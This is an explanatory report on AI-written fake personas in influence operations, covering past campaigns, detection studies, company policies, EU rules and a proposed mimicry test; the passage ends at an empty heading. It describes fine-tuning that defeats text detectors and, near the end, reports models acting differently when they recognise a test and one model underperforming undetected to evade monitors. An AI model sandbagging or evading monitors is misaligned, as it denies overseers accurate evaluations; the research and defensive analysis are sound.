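People wrote as members of other groups long before chatbots existed. Around the 2016 US election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Black American activists under names such as "Blacktivist". The 2018 US indictment of the agency describes hundreds of employees, some working night shifts to match American time zones. Managers checked whether posts looked authentic and told writers how to improve them.

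According to the indictment, the agency's project had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016. The budget also paid for campaigns aimed at Russians and people in other countries, so the cost of the Black American personas alone is unknown. A chatbot could now do much of the drafting and correcting. But OpenAI's June and August reports do not include budgets, so they do not show how much money the operators saved.

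Invented journalists are not new either. OpenAI compared the seven Iranian bylines to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign in 2017. America's adversaries are also not the only ones behind such operations. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta recalls a 2022 investigation of pro-Western operations linked to the Pentagon, which involved well over 100 accounts.

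### Whether the operations change anything

Better writing does not guarantee influence. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers the campaigns' effect on public opinion uncertain. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 remarks carried by LAist that AI helped operators produce and translate more text but did not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

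The comment campaigns of 2026 support Nimmo's argument. The Iranian articles complicate it, because polished writing probably helped the operators reach other people's audiences. For that purpose, a few articles good enough for an editor to accept were more useful than thousands of comments.

Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren argue that propaganda can work without changing anyone's mind. In an interview with Dean Jackson for Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), they described their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread false stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

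Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in posts about Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore measure its spread in three steps:

1. Count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy in the weeks before the story appeared, and find the share that also contained the word, such as "Cartier". It was close to zero.
2. Calculate the same share for the week after the story appeared.
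3. Treat the increase as the story's share of the conversation, and average it over 11 stories.

The average was about 8%. Linvill thinks politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe, so steering the conversation could be as powerful as persuading people.

That 8% is good evidence that the stories attracted attention, but it does not measure belief. A post calling the Cartier story fake adds as much to the count as a post repeating it as true. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that spread widely are more likely to be documented, so the average for all the campaign's invented stories could be lower.

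The study has limited bearing on persona mimicry because Storm-1516 relied on influencers who already had followers. But if the aim is only to start a conversation, a false persona may not have to convince anyone for long. Readers who don't trust an invented Akron retiree might still repost the retiree's complaint to argue with it. Kalla found a small effect on attitudes after eight weeks of covert persuasion, but the experiment did not measure what people talked about, so it does not rule out this kind of influence.

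### Which operations come to light

Researchers can study only the operations that somebody has found, and bad imitations are easier to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 operations use clumsy English and 20 sound native. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the others, they will expose 40 clumsy operations and 2 convincing ones, so clumsy operations will make up 95% of known cases but only 80% of the total. The full-width commas and the "Svetofor coalition" may therefore reflect how operators get caught more than how well they usually write.

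An operation's reach can bias the sample in the opposite direction, because one that gets into newspapers attracts investigators. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones the company found, not as typical misuse. Successful operations may therefore be more common among published cases than among all attempts.

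AI companies also see little of operations that do not use their products. Someone who runs a downloaded model can write comments without any company seeing the prompts, and OpenAI notes that one Chinese strategy favours downloadable Chinese models. Operators who stay on ChatGPT may be less careful than those who have moved to models on their own computers. In Anthropic's cases, apart from one about copying its models' abilities, the misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models. The cases therefore don't show what operators could do with the best models of December 2026.

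The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI wants to build data centres in the United States, and its June report linked criticism of data centres to covert Chinese activity, although it did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims about stolen data. A company may want to look vigilant without suggesting that its product makes propaganda much more effective. Graphika sells monitoring services, so it benefits when clients take such threats seriously.

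Journalists found articles under the invented bylines and spoke to a publisher who had printed one, but outsiders can't easily check what ChatGPT contributed because OpenAI holds the prompts. If OpenAI gave independent researchers a sample of the operators' drafts from before and after ChatGPT revised them, native speakers could rate how American each version sounded without knowing which was which. The difference in ratings would show how much the model helped the operators sound American.

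## Whether style analysis still exposes machine-written personas

Keyboards, copied articles and account locations helped expose the influence operations of 2026. Someone who has only the text of a comment must judge by its style, and most people do this badly. Trained software does much better in experiments, but its accuracy drops sharply against models that have learned from real social media posts.

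### Human readers

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people a Reddit post and two discussions of it side by side. Reddit users wrote one discussion, and GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B wrote the other, with the same number of comments. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks mistook the model's discussion for the human one 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They made more mistakes with Llama 3 (44%) than with GPT-4o (34%).

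The models received only an instruction to behave like Reddit users, with no personas. Passing as an unspecified Reddit user is easier than passing as a Glasgow pensioner, because almost any informal comment could plausibly come from one.

Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge. The 58 participants who got at least 80% right mostly cited style, saying that the models lacked sarcasm and humour or sounded too formal. Some complained that the models wrote too much, although the prompt had asked for comments about as long as the real ones. But each participant judged only about six pairs, and someone guessing has an 11% chance of getting at least five of six right. Some of the 58 may therefore have been lucky, and their explanations may be wrong.

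A conversation gives a suspicious reader more evidence. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, completed 1,023 games. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human.

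| Machine | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | – |

Both prompts instructed the models to seem human in a Turing test. The persona prompt also instructed them to be an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

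Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. This result shows that the model matched their idea of a human, or avoided their idea of an AI. Nobody compared its messages with those of real introverted young people, so the result does not show that it wrote like one. The human participants had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had.

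The undergraduates could ask about campus life, so they were the closest this study came to having insider judges. They picked Llama with its persona as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the online workers. Shared knowledge may have helped, but the undergraduates did better with nearly every kind of question, so they may simply have been better interrogators. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 69% of games, even though the actual human was a fellow student.

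Frequent chatbot use did not make interrogators more accurate. This differs from the test in which five daily users of language models made one error on 300 articles, perhaps because an article contains much more text than a five-minute chat. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway.

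Tests judged by acquaintances are harder for a model, but one from November 2026 is too small to show how much harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of their team from ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues chose the system over another friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and the true rate behind the first could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

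### A trained classifier on three platforms

Software can measure regularities that readers overlook. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with downloadable weights on replies to real social media posts. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The models imitated 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts, writing 20 replies for each. At first they received only the post and a description of the user's interests and style, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies.

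The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, to separate the models' replies from real ones. Half the replies were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. Its accuracy was lowest on X, which suggests that replies there are the easiest to imitate.

These conditions favoured the classifier, because its training and test replies were of the same kind. The models also had to answer in one sentence, while the real users had no such limit. Word count was among the more useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit, so part of the 85% may reflect the one-sentence limit rather than the models' style.

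Pagan and colleagues next tried to make the replies more realistic, a process they call calibration. Giving the models samples of the user's writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by a few percentage points, and so did giving them related earlier posts. They also had each model write 20 versions of every reply and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. With all of these changes, the main classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

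For most models, replies written with a description of the user were as easy to detect as replies written without one, or slightly easier. By contrast, Jones and Bergen's persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success, but it told the model to write in a way that people do not expect from a chatbot, and people were the judges. A classifier can also use clues that few people would notice, such as average word length. Telling a model to write as a retired Akron resident may therefore convince other residents but still leave traces that software can detect.

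Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning apparently leaves a recognisable style, such as the overuse of names in the conversations. Size made no visible difference in Llama, whose 70-billion-parameter version was about as detectable as the 8-billion-parameter one. That comparison covers only one model family from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

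Emotional tone was one of the most persistent clues that a model had written a reply. Before calibration, the models' replies differed from real ones in toxicity, affection and optimism. On X, hashtags and emojis were also clues. Calibration made those two clues less useful, but word length then became the best clue on all three platforms.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the person would say. They scored how close each reply was in meaning to the user's real one, with 1 meaning practically the same. The table gives the median scores for replies written from the description alone and for replies chosen from the 20 calibrated versions in two different ways.

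| Platform | Description only | Version rated most human | Version closest to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The most human-sounding versions were further from the real reply than the uncalibrated ones, but calling this a trade-off may be too strong. The version rated most human was also the closest in meaning to the real reply in 5% to 10% of cases. Two unrelated ways of choosing from 20 versions would agree 5% of the time, and competing ones would agree less often. Sounding human and matching the real reply's meaning therefore seem nearly independent, so a version that does both is rare but possible.

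Matching the real reply is also a strict standard, since the same person might have answered the post in many other ways. An operator inventing an Akron retiree has no real reply to match, but does need the comment to oppose the levy. A version chosen only for its style might stray from that argument.

### Models trained on real posts

Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mixed effects, but *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that it made detection much harder. The researchers had two GPT-4o models and two Llama models write tweets on 11 controversial topics, including Brexit and abortion. They then fine-tuned each model on unrelated tweets and repeated the test. Half of the tweets in each detection test were real. The table shows detection accuracy for the full-size GPT-4o when the prompt gave only a topic and an opinion.

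| Detector | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61% | 54% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the stylistic differences between GPT-4o's tweets and those written by people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were longer and contained far more emojis, but both differences were negligible afterwards.

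The 71.6% figure applies only when the defender has tweets from the operator's own fine-tuned model, which an operator would normally keep private. A classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o tweets was right only 50.5% of the time on the fine-tuned model's tweets. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection is not feasible with these methods when the exact model is private.

Their figures for GPT-4o are slightly more encouraging. A classifier trained on tweets from a different fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 69% accuracy, and one trained on tweets from a fine-tuned Llama reached 67%. Defenders can apparently recover most of the lost accuracy by training on imitations they generate themselves instead of ordinary chatbot text. But the researchers fine-tuned all of these models on tweets from the same collection, and a real defender would not know what an operator had used. An accuracy of 67% is also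 poor when half the tweets are fake, and much worse when few are.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, obtained a similar result in English and German. They gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's replies to political tweets and had it answer a fourth tweet, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning on other users' replies. A classifier then classified each reply as coming from a person, the prompted model or the fine-tuned one. Its F1 score was 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German for the prompted replies, and 0.64 and 0.69 for the fine-tuned ones. Guessing among three equally common sources would score about 0.33, so the fine-tuned replies were still fairly detectable.

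The prompted replies used conjunctions differently from people's replies and were more often positive in tone. Counting which words occurred identified them almost as well as the best combination of methods did. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to real users on every group of features measured, including grammar and emotion.

The type of model probably explains much of the disagreement about fine-tuning. Dawkins, Münker and their colleagues started with chatbots, which have a polished default style that fine-tuning can remove. Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped chatbots most, while several base models, which had no chatbot style to remove, became easier to detect. They also fine-tuned the models only after adding writing samples and earlier posts, which had already removed some of the differences.

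All of these experiments used texts the researchers had generated themselves. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, also tested their detectors on real bots. They had two models imitate more than 6,000 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and trained detectors on the results. The best detector gave a machine-written message a higher score than a human one in 97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that had not been trained on the imitations did so in 60% to 70% of pairs.

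The real bots were Twitter accounts that other researchers had identified because some of their messages revealed that a language model was writing them. The best of the new detectors got only 72% of pairs right on these accounts, though the older detectors did worse, at 54% to 62%. A fall was to be expected, because the bots came from a different platform and used different models. Accounts whose operators are careful to remove such revealing messages might be harder to detect.

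### Whether machine text is more or less varied

Several of these detectors rely on how varied a text's vocabulary is, but studies disagree about whether human or machine text is more varied. Dawkins and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, models tended to repeat words more than real Twitter users did. Bassignana and colleagues' results on Reddit agree with this finding, but Zeng and Nini's results for GPT-4o do not. At least four differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

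Length has the most predictable effect. Suppose a person writes a tweet of 12 words, all different, and a model writes one of 40 words, 34 of them different. Their type-token ratios are 1 and 0.85, but if the first 12 words of the model's tweet are also all different, cutting it to 12 words removes the gap. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, models wrote longer tweets than people did, so length probably accounts for part of the result. Zeng and Nini compared texts of equal length.

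Genre affects how well style analysis exposes a machine-written persona, because people repeat themselves more in some kinds of writing than in others. An office worker may end every email with the same two sentences, a habit that a model that varies its phrasing will not reproduce. A single tweet is too short for a person or a model to repeat much, so this difference is harder to detect there.

The prompt determines how much material the model has to work with. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, GPT-4o rewrote an existing text, which supplied names, events and details. Dawkins and colleagues gave their models a one-line topic and opinion, and a model writing a whole tweet from so little may repeat the same point.

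The studies also measure different kinds of variety. The type-token ratio measures how varied the words are within one text. A model could use a rich vocabulary in each of a hundred comments and still begin them all the same way. Participants in the Collective Turing Test read several comments by supposedly different people, and some said that repetitive language had revealed the models. A program that scored each comment separately could have missed this repetition.

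An analyst therefore cannot treat either a rich or a repetitive vocabulary as a sign of machine writing in general.

### From suspicious posts to fake accounts

Most detection experiments use equal numbers of human and machine texts, but fake accounts are usually a small minority on a real platform. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine accounts. The table compares this hypothetical platform with a balanced experiment.

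| | Balanced experiment | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 50 | 4,950 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are fake | 94% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but on the platform about six of every seven accounts it flags are genuine. Against the fine-tuned GPT-4o, its accuracy is 71.6%. If that meant equal error rates for human and machine text, the detector would flag 716 fake accounts and about 28,000 genuine ones, so only 2.5% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

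Combining several posts from each account can make detection much more accurate, which is why Trokhymovych and colleagues average the scores of a user's messages. A simpler rule is to check five posts and flag the account if the detector flags at least three. If the 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate now apply to single posts, and errors on different posts are independent, this rule would catch 942 of the 1,000 fake accounts and wrongly flag about 115 genuine ones, so 89% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

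In practice, errors are not independent, because a person's style carries over from one post to the next. Suppose that 1% of genuine users write so much like a chatbot that the detector flags 90% of their posts, and that the false alarm rate for everyone else is slightly lower, so the overall rate is still 5%. The same rule would flag about 1,050 genuine accounts, nearly all of them from that 1%, and fewer than half of the flagged accounts would be fake. Checking more posts would not clear these users, because each new post would probably look suspicious too.

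Pooling also does little to expose accounts that post only once. If several hundred fake Akron residents each post one comment about the levy, no account has a second post to pool. Investigators would have to compare comments across accounts, looking for the uniformity that caricature produces. An operator can also keep an account below the threshold by writing some posts by hand and generating others. If a detector does no better than guessing on single posts, as GPTZero did with the fine-tuned models, averaging a hundred of its scores will not help.

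### Genuine writers who look like machines

The innocent users in that 1% might include people who write formally, learned English as a second language or ask a chatbot to correct their grammar. Dawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in warning that detectors may wrongly flag some people more often than others, depending on their demographic group or language skills.

Depending on its training data, a detector could be more or less likely to mistake dialect speakers for machines. Models default to standard English, and participants in the Collective Turing Test took slang and typing errors as signs of a human. A detector trained on ordinary chatbot text may therefore be less likely to flag someone who writes "he were late". If it were trained on personas that overuse such forms, it could count them as evidence of a machine.

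Neither possibility has much direct evidence. Pagan, Dawkins, Münker and their colleagues report results by model and platform, or by language, but not by the writer's dialect or first language. An average false alarm rate of 5% could mean a rate close to 5% for everyone, or 2% for most users and 30% for a tenth of them.

Asking a chatbot whether a neighbour's comment is genuine may be even less reliable. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether texts came from a person or a machine. GPT-4o's scores imply that it mislabelled roughly 44% of the 1,000 human texts. Several other models from 2024 and 2025 also mistook human text for machine text too often, but most of the 2026 models rarely made this error.

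### The same test on newer models

Yuan and colleagues also come closest to tracking detection across model generations. They gave the same 1,000 prompts to all 15 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had each model judge its own texts and every other model's.

Newer models were harder to detect in this test, but detection improved faster than imitation. Averaged over all the judges, accuracy was 80% for texts by Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest to identify, and 73% for those by Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest. As judges, the two oldest models averaged 52%, because they labelled almost everything human, while the eight models from 2026 averaged 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99% of the time, including on Claude's texts.

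That result does not apply directly to personas. The prompts specified 150 to 300 words of plain prose on a set topic, much longer than posts on X, and did not tell the models to pass as a particular kind of person. The human texts also came from a public dataset released by 2024, so the newer judges may have been trained on some of them, which would make those texts easier to recognise as human.

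Models have more trouble judging conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), they read two dialogues and picked the one between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better, with some clear exceptions. In another experiment, described in Agarwal's *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (2026), seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. Judges would produce this result if they assumed everyone was human, as the oldest models did in Yuan and colleagues' study.

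*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people in more than 72,000 tests. Only one of the six tasks was conversation. The others included captioning images and estimating colours, so a narrowing gap overall is weak evidence about written personas.

Jones and Bergen used the same persona prompt with two generations of OpenAI models. When they repeated their test with 15-minute chats, GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. Online workers chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, compared with 76% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier test. This drop does not show that GPT-5 is worse at imitation, because the chats were three times as long and the participants were different. Llama 3.1's score also fell, from 65% to 56%, with the same persona in both tests, although that difference could be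 due to chance. The researchers had also picked the persona because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and Llama, so another prompt might have suited GPT-5 better.

No study reviewed here repeats the same persona test on successive models while keeping the readers, text length and detector the same. The fine-tuning experiments, which produced the steepest falls in detection, used models from 2024 and 2025. None of the studies tested whether the strongest models of December 2026 can match those results from a prompt alone.

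## How laboratories could test and govern this ability

AI companies are well placed to run the same persona test on each new model because they have access to it before release, including versions that rarely refuse harmful requests. They can also see how people use the models they host. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already forbid most deceptive personas. All three also assess manipulation in some form, but Anthropic's published test of influence campaigns does not measure whether a model can pass as a member of a group.

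### What the usage rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* addresses group personas most directly. It bars users from creating fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where a message comes from, how many people hold a view, or whether they are dealing with a human. Its examples include sockpuppets (accounts one person secretly runs under several names) and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Users also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns. Parody, satire and fiction are allowed if clearly disclosed. Businesses that offer consumers a chatbot built on Claude must tell them it is an AI.

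Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from deceptively impersonating "an individual (living or dead)". An invented Akron retiree isn't a real person, so this rule doesn't clearly apply. But Google also forbids deceptive actions in general and passing off AI output as purely human work to deceive people. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

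OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but do not define impersonation. They also ban political campaigning, which OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Its examples include fake voter letters, comments and testimonials. Several hundred invented comments against the Akron levy would therefore break the rules both as mass campaigning and as fakes. A real resident could still ask ChatGPT to help edit a speech for a council meeting.

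All three companies' rules depend mainly on what the user does with the text, not on its dialect or quality. They allow a comment in a novel but forbid the same comment posted under a news story, and the request usually doesn't show which use the user intends.

### Manipulation in the risk frameworks

The companies also publish risk frameworks that set the capability levels at which a model needs closer study or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other categories. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on campaigning and investigations of misuse.

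In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI has not restored manipulation as a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a critical level at which someone could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected. A model that reaches a critical level must pass a safety review before public launch. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked" levels in certain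 domains to identify less extreme risks sooner.

Anthropic uses two tiers, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different sets of safeguards.

- Tier 1: the model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors.
- Tier 2: the model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

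A model could imitate a Glasgow pensioner perfectly without reaching any of these levels, because they concern automation or changes in belief. It could also reach Tier 1 by setting up accounts and scheduling posts, even if its impersonations convinced nobody in Glasgow.

### European transparency duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

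The exceptions could cover some columns by invented journalists. A newspaper that reviews an AI-written column and takes editorial responsibility for it does not have to label it. Providers also do not have to mark text when their system only helps with standard editing, so if someone writes a column under a false name and has a chatbot correct the English, the text might not need a mark. Covert operators are also unlikely to tell readers about AI use even when they are required to.

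A separate part of the Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them dates from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. This is probably one reason manipulation appears in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks. But the code does not specifically require developers to test whether a model can pass as a member of a social or regional group.

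### What Anthropic's influence test measures

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of several social media platforms, where the model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks. It could create or acquire accounts, post, and track how its posts performed. Like real platforms, the simulation banned accounts and limited how often they could post. In one scenario, the model tried to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it looked for divisions between demographic groups and wrote emotional, culturally tailored messages to inflame those divisions.

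The researchers used a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has less training to refuse harmful requests. They ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. The higher levels had more personas, different platforms and longer campaigns. The table shows the median scores out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Model (helpful-only) | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
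| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the campaign's targets, so it could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

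Simulated readers are an even bigger problem for measuring persona mimicry. If Claude stereotypes how Akron retirees write, a retiree simulated by Claude may share the stereotype and accept the caricature. Anthropic doesn't describe comparing the output with authentic writing or having members of the imitated groups judge it. The scores measure how well a model carries out a campaign, which it could do with personas that no one in those groups would believe.

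*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in the system card for the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety points, none of which concerns persuasion or the imitation of groups, though this summary may not mention every test.

### A test with insiders and human rivals

A direct test of persona mimicry would have nine steps:

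1. Choose the groups with their members' involvement. Akron residents, for example, would help decide what kinds of writing to test and which prompts would be insulting. The company would pay them, and a group could decline to take part.
2. Collect authentic texts. Members write new comments on set topics without using a chatbot, so the model cannot have seen the comments in training. The organisers check where the writers come from, and do not exclude those who write standard English.
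3. Recruit human outsiders to attempt the same imitation. They receive the same topics and examples as the model, two hours to prepare, as the police trainees had, and a prize for passing.
4. Ask the model for the persona explicitly. The prompt names the group and its dialect, and includes examples. The company uses a helpful-only version, lets it write several drafts, and repeats the test after fine-tuning it on the group's writing.
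5. Test single posts and hour-long conversations. In the conversations, an insider chats with a member, a human outsider or the model, and software equalises the reply times.
6. Use insider judges, who decide whether each writer belongs to the group without knowing how many do. A second panel of outsiders judges the same texts, because many readers of a local story live elsewhere.
7. Check for copying and caricature. Software searches the imitations for sentences from the examples. Analysts count how often each dialect feature occurs and what share of the texts contain it.
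8. Run machine-text detectors on all the texts, and report false alarms separately for each group.
9. Repeat the test for each model generation. Include some texts by the previous model, to show whether the judges have become stricter.

The human outsiders may also need some feedback from a coach, because a real operator would not settle for an employee's first attempt. The model's drafts should be limited too, and the simplest fair rule is to let each side submit its best text from the same number of attempts.

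Reporting false alarms by group would help courts as well as AI companies. Mikros notes that American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and recommends that forensic linguists measure error and bias across diverse populations.

The model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. The audit rated the model as internally treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

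A model might deliberately write a poor imitation in a persona test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. Testers could check for this by comparing a model's imitations with the dialogue it writes for the same character when simply asked for a short story. If the character sounds much more authentic in the story, the test has probably underestimated the model's ability.

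### A worked example

Suppose the insider judges make 200 independent judgements of each kind of text. These figures are invented.

| Writer | Judgements | Accepted as a member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| The model | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Human outsiders | 200 | 90 (45%) |

The model's advantage over human outsiders is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. Chance could have made the difference larger or smaller, and the standard error measures by how much it would typically vary:

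standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 5 to 25 points. The model is very probably better than the outsiders, but its advantage could be small or large. About 750 judgements of each kind would narrow the interval to 5 points in each direction.

The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent. They would not be if 20 judges each rated ten of the model's texts and another 20 each rated ten texts by outsiders. Some judges are more trusting than others, so ten ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of ten people. If ratings by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 2 to 28 points.

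The 15-point advantage matters more than the 60% pass rate because an operator without the model could hire people to do the imitating. If the outsiders had also passed 60% of the time, the model's imitations would be no more convincing than theirs. If the model had passed 30% of the time and the outsiders 5%, the model would add a great deal despite its lower pass rate.

The comparison also corrects for how trusting the judges are. A lenient panel might accept 85% of the model's texts but also 84% of the outsiders' texts, which would make the model barely more convincing than the outsiders. Consenting judges who know that some writers are fake will probably be more suspicious than ordinary readers. That lowers the pass rates for everyone, so the raw rate is a poor predictor of how often readers would accept the model's texts under a real news story.

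An operator could also hire members of the group instead of outsiders, as the Russian front research centre did when it employed people in Latin America. These hires would presumably pass about as often as the genuine writers, and the model in the example does 25 points worse than that. A company should therefore publish the pass rates for the model, outsiders and genuine writers.

Even a model that was no more convincing than outsiders would make a campaign far cheaper. If an outsider writes ten comments an hour for $15, then 1,000 comments cost $1,500, and insiders would accept about 450 of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1,000 comments of 60 tokens each, with 3,000 tokens of instructions and examples per comment, would cost about $26, plus the cost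 of any reasoning.

### No special treatment

A company could run the test without changing anything else. Its rules already prohibit fraud and covert influence in any dialect, and most uses of a persona are harmless. The influence operations exposed in 2026 seldom depended on imitating a regional or ethnic dialect, and DiResta considers their effect on public opinion uncertain. A special rule for persona mimicry might burden novelists and dialect speakers without stopping much propaganda.

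This argument's weakness is that it relies on known operations, which may not be typical. A new model could make convincing personas much more common before any case became public. A company cannot tell from general rules when that has happened.

Regular testing would partly solve this problem, since a company can measure an ability without restricting it. If insiders still recognised nearly all the imitations, the company would have evidence for keeping its general rules unchanged. But if the model's advantage rose from 15 to 35 points in one generation, the company would have a reason to reconsider before releasing the model.

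### Monitoring accounts and patterns of use

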